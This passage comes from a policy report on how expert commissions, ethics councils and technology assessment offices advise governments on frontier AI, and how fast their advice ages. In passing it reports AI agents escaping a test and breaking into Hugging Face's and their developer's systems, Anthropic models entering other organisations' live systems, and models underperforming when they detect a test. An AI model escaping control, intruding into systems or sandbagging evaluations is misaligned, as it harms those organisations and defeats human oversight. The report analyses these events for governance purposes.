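| Protect outside researchers who test models | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable |
| Don't rely on training compute alone | A compute threshold defines frontier developers; the strictest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | A compute threshold combined with the cost of training |

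The order of events suggests that the group influenced the decisions in the first two rows. Early in 2025, Wiener's new bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added the duties on transparency and incident reporting and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom also credited the group when he signed the law.

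Whistleblower protection is a weaker example of the group's influence, because it was in Wiener's bill before the group published even its draft report. The legislature did not follow the advice in the fourth row, which was to protect researchers who test a model without the developer's permission, and these researchers can still face legal threats. The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits that Wiener had added in July, although the group had argued for more outside evaluation.

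The group did not invent most of the adopted ideas, which had already been in SB 1047. But the governor was willing to sign in 2025, as he had not been in 2024. SB 53 was a milder bill, without SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Experts Newsom had chosen himself had also endorsed disclosure and incident reporting, which made it harder for him to reject those measures and easier to explain his change of position. This is close to what Tama means by lending credibility to an existing idea.

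The group's influence is open to doubt because both politicians gained by crediting it. Newsom had appointed it, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature. Wiener might also have got a weaker transparency bill past the governor without any report. Even so, there is a specific change on record, with a date and a plausible mechanism, which is more than most advisory bodies can show. The group also fits Tama's pattern, because a governor chose its leaders, its subject was narrow and a political fight had just created demand for an answer.

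### Three studies from Germany's assessment office

Grunwald, the head of the TAB, gives three examples of studies with consequences beyond a debate.

The strongest example is a study of nanotechnology. In 2003, on the research committee's initiative, the Bundestag called on the government to support research into whether nanomaterials could harm people's health. Because the decision, year and committee are known, an outsider can check this in parliamentary records. The resolution's effect is less certain. The research ministry began funding a large project on the safety of nanomaterials in 2006, but by then Britain's Royal Society had published a widely read report on the same risks.

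A later study examined the effects of a long power failure across a large part of Germany and found that many people would probably die within days. Grunwald reports that this led to a critical review of civil protection and to measures to protect the public and infrastructure. He does not say which measures, or when the authorities took them, so the claim is harder to test. The study may well have changed how officials thought about dependence on electricity, which would be conceptual influence.

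The third study, written for the Bundestag, dealt with changing the clocks twice a year. Christian Democrats there passed it to their political group in the European Parliament. The study contributed to the Parliament's 2019 vote to end the practice if member states could agree on a timetable, although the Parliament had not asked for it. Many Europeans already wanted the change, and a public consultation by the European Commission in 2018 had drawn 4.6 million responses, most of them in favour. Six years after the vote, member states had not agreed on a timetable and the clocks still changed twice a year.

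Grunwald says that most TAB studies affect opinions and decisions more indirectly, especially when a technology is so new that the parties have no position on it yet. Members of the Bundestag have used TAB reports as source material for plenary debates on food waste and data mining, and ministries and funding agencies read the reports for their own work. Such indirect influence is plausible, and is what one would expect of an office that offers options. But Grunwald picked the three examples himself, so although they show that a TAB report can contribute to a decision, they don't show how often this happens.

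### The German Ethics Council's AI opinion

It is harder to find a decision that the German Ethics Council's opinion on AI changed. Some of its recommendations resemble laws, but the laws or their drafts came first. The council wanted platforms to give independent researchers access to data, but the EU's Digital Services Act, which had entered into force four months earlier, already provided for this on the largest platforms. The council also warned about automation bias, and the AI Act requires developers to help the people who supervise high-risk systems stay aware of it. The European Commission had put that requirement in its 2021 draft, two years before the opinion.

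The council's suggestion that officials might have to justify following an algorithm's recommendation is a more promising test. Neither EU law contained a general rule of that kind, so adding such a rule to German administrative law would be good evidence of the council's influence. There is no sign of one so far.

The German government asked the German Ethics Council to examine the situation of intersex people, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. In 2012 the council recommended, among other things, letting them register their sex as "other". The Bundestag adopted this recommendation only in part the following year, when it changed the law to let registrars leave the entry blank. It added a third category in 2018, after the Constitutional Court had ordered it to act.

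That opinion had advantages that the one on AI lacked. It dealt with a specific legal problem affecting a small group of people, the government had asked for advice on it, and the Bundestag could solve much of the problem by changing one clause. The opinion on AI covered four fields and made recommendations for schools, doctors, platforms and several levels of government, so a ministry would have had to search it for something to put in a bill.

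The AI opinion may have had an effect even though no new law followed. Its central question, whether a system expands or diminishes what people can do, could shape how officials write procurement rules or how teachers think about software. Ethics advice probably works this way more often than through legislation. A researcher could check whether the council's distinctions appear more often in ministries' documents after March 2023 than before. But any change would be hard to attribute to the council, because ChatGPT spread during the same months and changed how nearly everyone in government talked about AI.

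### Independence and closeness to politics

The TAB works to the Bundestag's orders and can name some decisions that followed its reports, while the more independent Ethics Council can name few on AI. Nine articles collected in *Governing with Evidence* (Pichler, König and Wagner, 2026), covering advisory bodies in several European countries, South Africa and the EU, cast doubt on whether this difference shows that closeness to politicians brings influence. According to the introductory note, the articles show that neither maximum autonomy nor close alignment with politics guarantees impact.

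Austria's research councils gained influence as they became more independent, while Spain's lost influence. The German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises on universities and research, is not really independent, because it is deeply involved in negotiations between the federal government and the states, and much of its work is coordinating them. In Switzerland, the existing advisory bodies coped badly with the pandemic. According to the article on the Swiss case, this was because of their inward-looking structure, which led the government to use scientific advice unsystematically. Switzerland has since set up a network to connect the advisers with each other and with the government's crisis managers.

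According to one article on Austria, autonomy works best in clearly defined areas, while autonomous advice on broader matters may lose its connection with policy. For frontier AI, this would favour giving an independent body a limited technical question, such as whether a safety test measures what its developer claims. A body meant to coordinate several ministries would need closer ties to them.

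Pichler and colleagues note that when a procedure requires advice, an independent adviser can help a politician justify a decision or shift responsibility for it to the adviser. The government may then follow the advice almost every time, so counting adopted recommendations would overstate the advisers' influence.

The collection has clear limits as evidence, as its editors acknowledge. They received fewer contributions on evaluation than they had hoped for. Many of the articles concern councils that advise on research policy, where the main question is often how the state should support science. Regulating companies that keep much of their evidence secret is a different problem. Influence is also harder to measure when advisers and officials develop a policy together over several months, because nobody can say what the officials would have done alone.

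### What selection hides

Crises increase the demand for reform with or without a commission, so some of the influence that Tama found after crises may be due to the crises. His ratings reduce this problem because he asked people about the commission's own impact, but they cannot remove it. A better test would compare similar crises in which governments did and did not appoint a commission. That would be difficult because governments don't make this choice at random. In Britain, for example, whether ministers hold an inquiry depends strongly on their short-term efforts to avoid blame.

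Tama included every national security commission of his period, failures as well as successes, so he did not select for success. But he studied only security commissions, and the US government has created more than 200 commissions on all subjects since 1983, according to ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. He expects commissions on domestic policy and in other countries to have similar effects after a crisis, but says that this still needs research. Frontier AI involves both security and domestic policy, since its risks include attacks on infrastructure but many of the rules would apply to ordinary commercial products.

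The single cases are more vulnerable to selection bias. The California group is prominent partly because a law followed its report. Other states have had AI task forces whose recommendations led to no action, and few people have reason to write about them. Grunwald's three studies make up fewer than two per cent of the TAB's reports, but that figure is not a success rate, because he offered them as examples and did not review the rest.

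The evidence does not support a ranking of the four kinds of body either, because governments give them different work. They often give expert commissions questions that a ministry is ready to settle, while ethics councils get disputes that may last for decades. If the California group had spent two years on human authorship and the Ethics Council had advised on reporting deadlines, their records might look very different.

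The White House's Super Intelligence Force will soon present the same problem. Tama's findings suggest it has a good chance of influence because the president created it after a crisis, although its broad mandate counts against it. If Congress makes incident reporting compulsory in 2027, the Force's supporters could credit its February report. But the breakouts of 2026 would have been a reason to pass such a law anyway, and Lori Trahan was already working on wider reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act before the report was due. Judging the Force fairly will require a copy of her draft as it stands before February.

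## Whether advice can keep pace with frontier AI

Critics of advisory bodies say that advice on frontier AI is out of date by the time it is delivered, and some advisers partly agree. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), wrote when introducing its first interim update in October 2025 that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, because significant changes could happen within months or sometimes weeks. Germany's ethics council and AI commission each took more than two years, which looks far too slow by that standard, but whether it was depends on how they spent the time and what they were advising on.

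### Where the time goes

Delays add up as a government creates the body, somebody chooses the topic, the members study it, and politicians respond.

| Body | Creation | Choice of topic | Study | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Council, opinion on AI | None, the council already existed | None, the Bundestag's president asked for it | 29 months | No deadline, and no clear decision so far |
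| Bundestag's AI commission | About three months before work began | Settled in the motion | About 25 months | Revised government strategy five weeks later, mostly settled beforehand |
| TAB | None today | Up to 18 months | Varies; the current programme fits 12 studies into about 18 months | No deadline |
| California's working group | Almost none, the governor named its leaders as he vetoed a bill | Set by the governor | Nine months | Three months until he signed a law |
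| UN scientific panel | About 17 months from agreement to appointments | Set by its terms of reference | Under five months for a preliminary report | No deadline |

Setting up an advisory body can take longer than any other step. Grunwald recounts that the Bundestag first debated an assessment office in 1973, two of its commissions considered the idea in the 1980s, and the TAB opened in 1990. Governments must repeat this step for each temporary body but not for a permanent one. A determined president can act quickly, however, and the Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting 11 days after Trump announced it.

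Permanent bodies can lose time choosing topics. If a new kind of AI agent appears the week after the Bundestag's committee has approved a TAB programme, the next programme is almost 18 months away. For questions that come up at random times, the wait is nine months on average. Some studies then can't start until earlier ones finish.

Politicians often take longer to act on advice than advisers take to produce it. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, whose risk scale probably influenced the EU's AI Act, finished in 13 months. Authorities were due to begin enforcing the Act in August 2026, 82 months after the commission reported. Had the commission worked twice as fast, the time from its start to enforcement would have been only about 7 per cent shorter. California moved much faster because a senator already had a bill before the legislature.

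### How far AI moves in the meantime

One way to estimate the effect of delay is to use the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks and rates each task by how long people took to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's January 2026 figures show a slower rate over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months.

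If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The Bundestag's AI commission reported 28 months after its creation. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would double 28 ÷ 4 = 7 times in that period, growing by a factor of 2^7 = 128.

| Time that passes | Example | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
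|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months | Bundestag's AI commission | 128-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 months | A yearly report | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 9 months | California's working group | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 120 days | Super Intelligence Force | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a 28-month inquiry began, the best model at the end could do 128-hour tasks at the faster rate of progress (over three working weeks) or 16-hour tasks at the slower one (two working days). Either way, the members would be advising on a very different product from the one they started with. But the two results differ by a factor of eight, so the size of the change depends heavily on the assumed rate.

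The method becomes useless over longer periods. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, typically takes five to seven years to produce its reports, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). At the faster rate, five years would mean 15 doublings, or growth by a factor of almost 33,000, which is too large to plan around.

In May 2026 METR itself warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have confirmed the 128-hour figure. It has since added much longer tasks, but in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

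The chart is also a better guide to work that a computer can check, such as coding, than to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a commission's description of AI in workplaces will go out of date more slowly than its benchmark scores.

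Progress may also be speeding up. METR studied internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A doubling time based on past years may therefore be too long for the coming year.

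### Which advice ages quickly

Some statements in a report will be wrong within months, while others may hold for decades, so even a 128-fold increase in task lengths would not make the report 128 times less useful.

Statements about what models can do go out of date fastest. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) put the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at about 25 per cent. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) says the UN's scientific panel gave a figure of 88 per cent the following July. The two scores may not cover exactly the same problems, but a committee still relying on the first would have badly misjudged the models of 2026.

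Reassuring findings can also go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second full safety report that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That summer OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The incident did not meet their definition because it ended, but a minister who had relied on their finding would have been poorly prepared for it.

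Thresholds become outdated when developers find new ways to improve their models. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in their October article that the gains of 2025 had come largely without bigger training runs. Advisers who had chosen a training-compute threshold a year earlier could have missed some of the models they were worried about.

Advice about rights, liability and institutions usually lasts longer because it depends less on the technology. The Bundestag's AI commission made a forecast about human-level systems that soon looked weak. But its rule against discretionary decisions by systems that nobody can inspect is as sensible now as it was in 2020, because better models do not remove a citizen's right to go to court. A reliable way to inspect models would allow more systems to meet the rule without changing the rule itself.

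Such advice can still contain a hidden assumption about technology. The commission's focus on high-risk applications left out general-purpose models, so EU legislators had to add separate rules for them while already negotiating the AI Act.

Advice on jobs and schools probably goes out of date at an intermediate speed, since employers and teachers need time to adopt new tools. In 2025 over half the professional developers on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, reported using AI regularly, but AI's effect on the overall labour market was still limited.

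An advisory body could put capability figures in a dated annex for staff to update, and state in the main text which recommendations depend on them. Someone reading the report two years later would then know which parts may be out of date.

### A yearly report with updates

The *International AI Safety Report* is an attempt to combine speed with careful review. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Publication is timed to diplomatic summits, with a version ready for each of those in Seoul, Paris and India. This gives the report an audience of ministers, but AI companies don't schedule their releases around the summits.

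Planning for the second International AI Safety Report ran from February to July 2025, half the time between the two editions. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups commented on a full draft. The report used evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

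The newest evidence was therefore about two months old at publication, a short delay for a project with over 100 experts. But just before the next yearly report appears, that evidence is 14 months old. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 11-fold over that period.

The team introduced "Key Updates" to fill this gap. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, it found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain.

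The first update corrected figures that had changed a lot in nine months. Between January and August, the length of software task that the best models could complete in half of attempts grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent. Without the update, governments that relied on the report would have had the January figures until the following February.

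The team published unevenly, though, with nothing for nine months and then two updates and a full edition in about four. An update every four months, each with two months of preparation, would keep the newest evidence from ever being more than six months old. The horizon would then grow less than threefold before the next update, even at the faster rate. It is harder to tell whether the updates affected any decision, because the report makes no policy recommendations for a government to adopt.

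Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single report could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. The IPCC gains acceptance by having representatives of 195 states approve its summaries line by line, which is slow and gives politicians a chance to dilute the findings. Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN produce a broad report on AI with governments over several years, and that independent scientists write a narrow one on advanced AI every year.

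The UN chose a yearly report by scientists over one that governments approve line by line, so both reports now follow the faster process. Its panel can respond to events, but governments have less of a stake in findings they did not help to write. Line-by-line approval might not have won over the United States, which voted against the panel's members, and it would certainly have delayed the first report.

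### Experts on call

A permanent body can also save time by following a subject before anyone asks about it. In 2023 the TAB started a "Resilience Radar" to look for trends that could endanger critical infrastructure, and the radar's first report covered energy, food and transport. A similar radar for frontier AI would let the TAB's analysts start a study with much of the reading already done. The Bundestag would still need a way to commission that study between topic rounds. It could, for example, leave two of the 12 places in each round free for urgent questions.

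A permanent body does not guarantee quick advice. Switzerland had a standing commission on pandemics when COVID-19 arrived, but it played no role in the early stages. Zollinger (2026), in *The Servant of Two Masters*, explains that the federal health office thought it did not need the commission. The commission's mandate also did not specifically cover acute crises, and most of its members were doctors busy with their practical work. The government formally brought in outside epidemiologists only after much hesitation and considerable pressure.

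After the pandemic, Switzerland set up an advisory network run by six research and innovation organisations. The network consists of standing expert groups, each with three or four coordinators, and the first four groups cover cybersecurity, disinformation, public health and international challenges. Members are supposed to get to know officials before a crisis, so that neither side has to start from nothing when one comes. In a crisis, the government can set up an advisory body by issuing an order that names the members and sets their pay, their confidentiality duties and how they communicate with the public.

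This should shorten the creation stage considerably. But none of the first four groups is specifically about AI, and the network has no budget of its own, so busy experts may put other work first. The network is a pilot that runs until 2027, and nobody has evaluated it yet. Zollinger also has a stake in the matter, because he heads the secretariat of the Swiss Science Council, one of the six organisations. The government wants to dissolve the council because it says it now needs rapid ad hoc expertise, which it thinks a permanent body cannot provide.

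### Review dates and triggers

Advisers can also set a date for reviewing a recommendation, since it will become outdated. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider every year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers still fit the technology. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, so there are no results to judge. Annual reviews may be frequent enough, since a definition needs to change only when it starts to cover the wrong developers, which could happen much less often than models improve. However, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would still have to pass them.

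A trigger depends on an event instead of a date. The adviser recommends now what precaution a developer must take if its model can do a certain thing. For example, a commission could recommend outside testing for any model that can break into a well-protected server without human help. The commission would not have to predict whether models will be able to do this in one year or five, and legislators could debate the precaution before they needed it.

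Companies have already tried something similar. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released some of their models with extra safeguards because of the information the models could provide about biological and other weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed a risk. The trigger "if the developer cannot rule this out" suits frontier AI because proof of danger might arrive only after a model had been on sale for months. The weakness in 2025 was that each company wrote its own trigger and decided for itself when a model met it.

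Someone independent would have to do the measuring, and the UN panel's July report called the institutions for this "embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. A model that detects a test may also underperform on it, so that the trigger isn't set off when it should be. A commission could reduce this danger by naming a second trigger, such as a serious incident outside the laboratory, and a date on which the precaution takes effect even if neither trigger has been set off.

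### Is quick advice good enough?

Advisers who hurry may produce shallow work or just follow the news. Zollinger distinguishes evidence, which other researchers can check, from expertise, which specialists carry in their heads after years of work on a subject. In a crisis, governments rely more on expertise because it is available at once. He warns that this can damage credibility because the experts have no time for the usual scientific procedures.

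The evidence available soonest is sometimes the least reliable, and an adviser with a week to report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic might have had only informal staff polls. In those polls, held on the messaging service Slack, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount, and estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two.

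METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings a week later. Outside experts can therefore study a narrow question carefully in less than the 120 days that Trump's task force has, provided the company gives them access. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, as Infobae notes.

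The UN panel quickly produced its September brief on the Hugging Face attack, which was already in the news, but the brief still explained the causes in some depth. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that three factors could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together in a real system, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). The panel could work fast because others had studied these risks years earlier. The brief also came out just as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly, and a fuller report in the winter would have missed them.

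The brief seems weaker on the nature of the agents. According to ABC Color's Spanish account, the panel called their conduct malicious and took it to show that they lacked human-like consciousness, emotion and moral understanding. But a record of what an agent wrote and did cannot settle whether it is conscious. The German Ethics Council, in an opinion that took much longer to produce, argued at length that software has no intentions, and on that view it cannot be malicious. Calling the agents malicious could matter in a dispute over liability, because blaming them draws attention away from the people who built and ran them.

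News coverage also influences which problems advisers notice. The UN panel's broader report in July described how machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Phillips said this was one of the findings that struck her most. A group that wrote only about the latest incident would probably never have looked for it. A permanent body can keep such subjects in its regular programme and ask a few members to deal with emergencies.

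## Expertise, independence and survival

Even advisers who work quickly can be wrong if developers withhold important facts. The people who could supply those facts often work for a developer or own shares in one. A permanent office can train its own experts over many years, but only if politicians keep funding it.

### What advisers can learn about unreleased models

An adviser who wants to know about a model before its release can read published research, ask the company, ask a government institute that has tested the model, or use a legal right to information.

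| Source | What advisers can learn | What they may miss | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | How released models behave and which safety methods have worked | Unreleased models and unpublished failures | Every advisory body |
| Company briefings | Plans, internal results and the developer's own explanation | Whatever the company leaves out or has not noticed | Any body that a company agrees to brief |
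| Government tests | How a model behaved in tests that the company did not design | Models that the company did not submit, and results that the institute keeps confidential | Testing institutes, and advisers with whom they share results |
| Legal rights to information | Records that a company would prefer to keep private | Anything the advisers do not know to ask for | The EU's scientific panel, through the Commission; on paper, the OTA's board |

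The German Ethics Council, the Bundestag's study commissions and the TAB have to rely on published research and whatever companies choose to tell them.

A company can answer an adviser honestly and still leave out the most important fact, because the company may not know that fact itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. By then the company's agents had broken into parts of its own systems and Hugging Face's. An advisory body that asked for a briefing in June would probably not have heard about the break-ins. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into other organisations' live systems. Advisers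 therefore need some way to make a company search its records as well as report what it already knows.

A government institute chooses its own tests, so it can find problems the developer missed. But in Britain, developers give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily, and advisers outside the institute generally see only what it publishes.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. These evaluators could become another source of information for an advisory body, but how much they could tell it would depend on their agreements with the companies, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study showed. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that at most labs an outsider who disagrees with a decision can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. An advisory body is in the same position, so it particularly needs evidence that it can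 publish.

Legal rights to information are rarer, and in the United States some of the strongest belong to the OTA, which no longer operates. The Act of 1972 obliges federal departments to give the office the information it requests, and lets its board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Each party has half the board's votes, so if everyone votes, a subpoena needs some support from both. An OTA revived under the Act could apparently demand a developer's unpublished test results. The Act forbids it to run laboratories or test facilities, so it could not repeat the tests itself, but it could pay a university to try.

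A right to information is useful only if someone knows which records to request and can understand them. The people best able to do this have usually built frontier AI models themselves.

### The dispute over America's AI commission

Many members of the US National Security Commission on AI had industry experience. They included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) described the commissioners to Congress as a diverse group that included technologists, business executives and academics.

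Critics thought the members had too much in common. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, points out that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from the commission's recommendations, which included hundreds of millions of dollars in extra AI funding in a single defence bill.

Most of the dispute concerned the chair, Eric Schmidt. While he led the commission, he invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight, and then directly in several other AI start-ups, according to a CNBC investigation that Newsio (2022) republished. CNBC found no sign that he had broken the law or any ethics rule, but Walter Shaub, a former head of the US government's ethics office, called the investment a conflict of interest. He said it was "technically legal" but "not the right thing to do", the Denver Gazette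 reported. Schmidt was also an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* highlights a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019, when he was publicly warning about China's use of AI.

Schmidt declared his interests on a form that ran to 38 pages, compared with the usual dozen or so, according to EPIC (2021). But the commission withheld the whole form from the public. It also refused to open its meetings and records until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to do so. EPIC was still obtaining internal emails in January 2021, about six weeks before the final report, which shows that a temporary body can finish much of its work before outsiders find out how it was done.

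Nobody has shown that these interests changed the commission's advice. Congress had asked what the country should do about AI for its security, and members who owned no shares might also have recommended spending more on AI. EPIC had its own position, since it wanted the commission to propose binding limits on AI. Still, the recommendations favoured the industry that several members came from, and readers who could not see the chair's declaration had no good way to judge whether those ties had affected the advice.

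### What each remedy costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a body's founders to adopt, because no member has to leave. Members lose some privacy, which may put off wealthy or well-connected candidates. The conflicting interest also remains, and readers have to allow for it, which they cannot do if the disclosure form stays secret. A public summary of each member's employers, large investments and research funding would have answered many of the questions about Schmidt without the release of all 38 pages.

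Recusal means that a member takes no part in matters that affect their interests. It works well when the interest is narrow, as when a commissioner whose company sells one safety test leaves the room while the others discuss that test. Schmidt's investments were too broad for this, because many of the commission's proposals would have helped AI companies in general. If he had recused himself from all those discussions, he could have chaired little of the commission's work.

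Exclusion bars people with certain interests. The OTA's Act does this for the director and deputy director, who may not have any other job or hold a position in an organisation that works for the office. Exclusion shrinks the pool of candidates. On frontier AI, the remaining candidates' knowledge also goes out of date quickly, since somebody who left a developer a year ago knows last year's models. Former employees may still own shares, so the rule has to cover investments as well as jobs.

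To balance membership, founders accept that members have interests and choose people whose interests conflict. This takes time, because members bargain over the text, and it fails if the founders balance professions instead of interests. A cloud manager, a chip designer and a professor who depends on AI research grants would all gain from a bigger AI budget. The founders would also need people who expect to bear the risks, for instance from consumer groups or hospitals, but fewer of them could follow a technical argument about model testing.

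The best arrangement for frontier AI is probably to hear people with a financial stake as witnesses but keep them out of the drafting. The EU does roughly this by putting companies in its forum and independent experts on its panel. But a witness has less reason than a colleague to volunteer bad news, so the advisory body would also need former company employees or outside evaluators who can recognise an incomplete answer.

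### Why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed the OTA even though it had a bipartisan board, strict rules for its leaders and a good reputation. *On the Edge* (1995), an article from the American Institute of Physics, gives its 1995 budget as $21.97 million. Counts of its staff range from about 140 to 200, apparently because Congress capped permanent posts at 143 and some counts include contractors.

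In November 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut committee staff by a third. Senate leaders wanted to take $200 million out of the $2.4 billion budget for the legislative branch, and closing the OTA would provide 11 per cent of that saving. According to Harvard's Ash Center, the main motive was symbolic. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies to give his party the moral authority to demand much bigger cuts from the executive. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told a House committee that Congress should abolish the office because it did "good work and useful work".

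Senator Connie Mack, a Republican who led the effort to close the office, also complained that it produced information already in the public domain, which other agencies could collect. A Democratic senator had raised the problem of duplication as early as 1979. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, thought the office had done a decent job on some long-term studies but took too long. A full study took 18 months on average (Graves and Schuman 2019, *Fact Sheet*). Some Republicans suspected the staff of a left-wing bias and still resented their work on missile defence. Harry Reid, a Democrat, called the office a luxury that Congress could no longer afford.

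Roger Herdman, the OTA's last director, replied that many people advised Congress but had agendas, and that he worried it would have no way to sort through their advice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Charles Grassley, the Republican board member, told the Senate that the office's study of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration had saved $368 million, and that its warnings about a synthetic fuel programme had helped save $60 billion. The smaller sum alone would have paid for almost 17 years of the OTA at its 1995 budget. But other people made the decisions that Grassley credited to the office, and falling oil prices had also weakened the case for synthetic fuel.

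The argument about duplication is easier to check, because Congress tried doing without the office. In October 1995 the head of the GAO told the Los Angeles Times that his agency lacked the expertise to produce most of the OTA's high-technology reports, and an official at the Congressional Research Service also said that it could not replace the OTA. Both agencies were losing staff and had a reason to say they were overstretched, but they turned out to be right. Congress did not direct the GAO to build up its technology assessment until 2002, and the GAO produced only 16 assessments between then and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The OTA had issued about 50 publications a year, though many were shorter papers.

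Congress came close to saving the OTA. In June 1995 the House narrowly approved a plan to cut the office's budget by about a third and move it into the Library of Congress, according to Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*. The Librarian of Congress opposed the plan, which might have cut into the library's own budget. In July the Senate set aside a separate rescue amendment by 54 votes to 45, and negotiators from both chambers then agreed to close the office, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The OTA closed on 29 September 1995, as Houghton told the House in *In Memoriam* (1995).

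The OTA had admirers in both parties, but few members of Congress relied on it. Only committee chairs, the board, and the director in consultation with the board could start a study, so ordinary members could not order one. The chairs had jobs on their own committees to protect, since House committees lost a third of their staff between 1994 and 1996.

The decision has been hard to reverse. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against an amendment to restore some of the lost expertise, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). In nearly every Congress since 2001, members have introduced bills to restore the funding, according to the campaign group CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*.

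### Denmark, Britain and Australia

The Danish Board of Technology had the public profile that the OTA lacked. It became known abroad for "consensus conferences", at which ordinary citizens question experts and write their own report. The Danish government nevertheless stopped funding it from 2012. The board continued as a private non-profit foundation and kept some of its staff and methods, but it had to find clients to pay for its studies.

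The British government set up an AI Council in 2019, with members from industry, universities and public bodies. In January 2021 the council called for a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. The government still let the council end in 2023, the same year it created the taskforce on frontier models that became the AI Security Institute. Australia's government announced a permanent AI advisory body in 2024 but dropped the plan the following year, before the body had started work. At about the same time, it announced an AI safety institute.

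Both governments chose to pay for technical staff and do without a council. This makes sense if ministers mainly lack evidence about the models, because part-time advisers can seldom produce it. But an institute's staff work for the government, so they are less free to criticise its policy than a council's outside members. Neither country's institute can therefore fully replace a council as a source of unwelcome advice.

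Governments can also end a council less abruptly by merging it with another. Austria merged two of its research councils in 2023, and Pichler and colleagues present the result as combining two traditions of advice.

### Why the TAB has lasted

Grunwald recalls that many experts expected the TAB to fail quickly when it opened in 1990. It has outlasted several changes of majority and various coalitions. Its main subject has changed from innovation in the 2000s to sustainability in the 2010s, then to digitalisation and AI, and most recently to the resilience of infrastructure. Grunwald attributes its success largely to the separation of science from politics.

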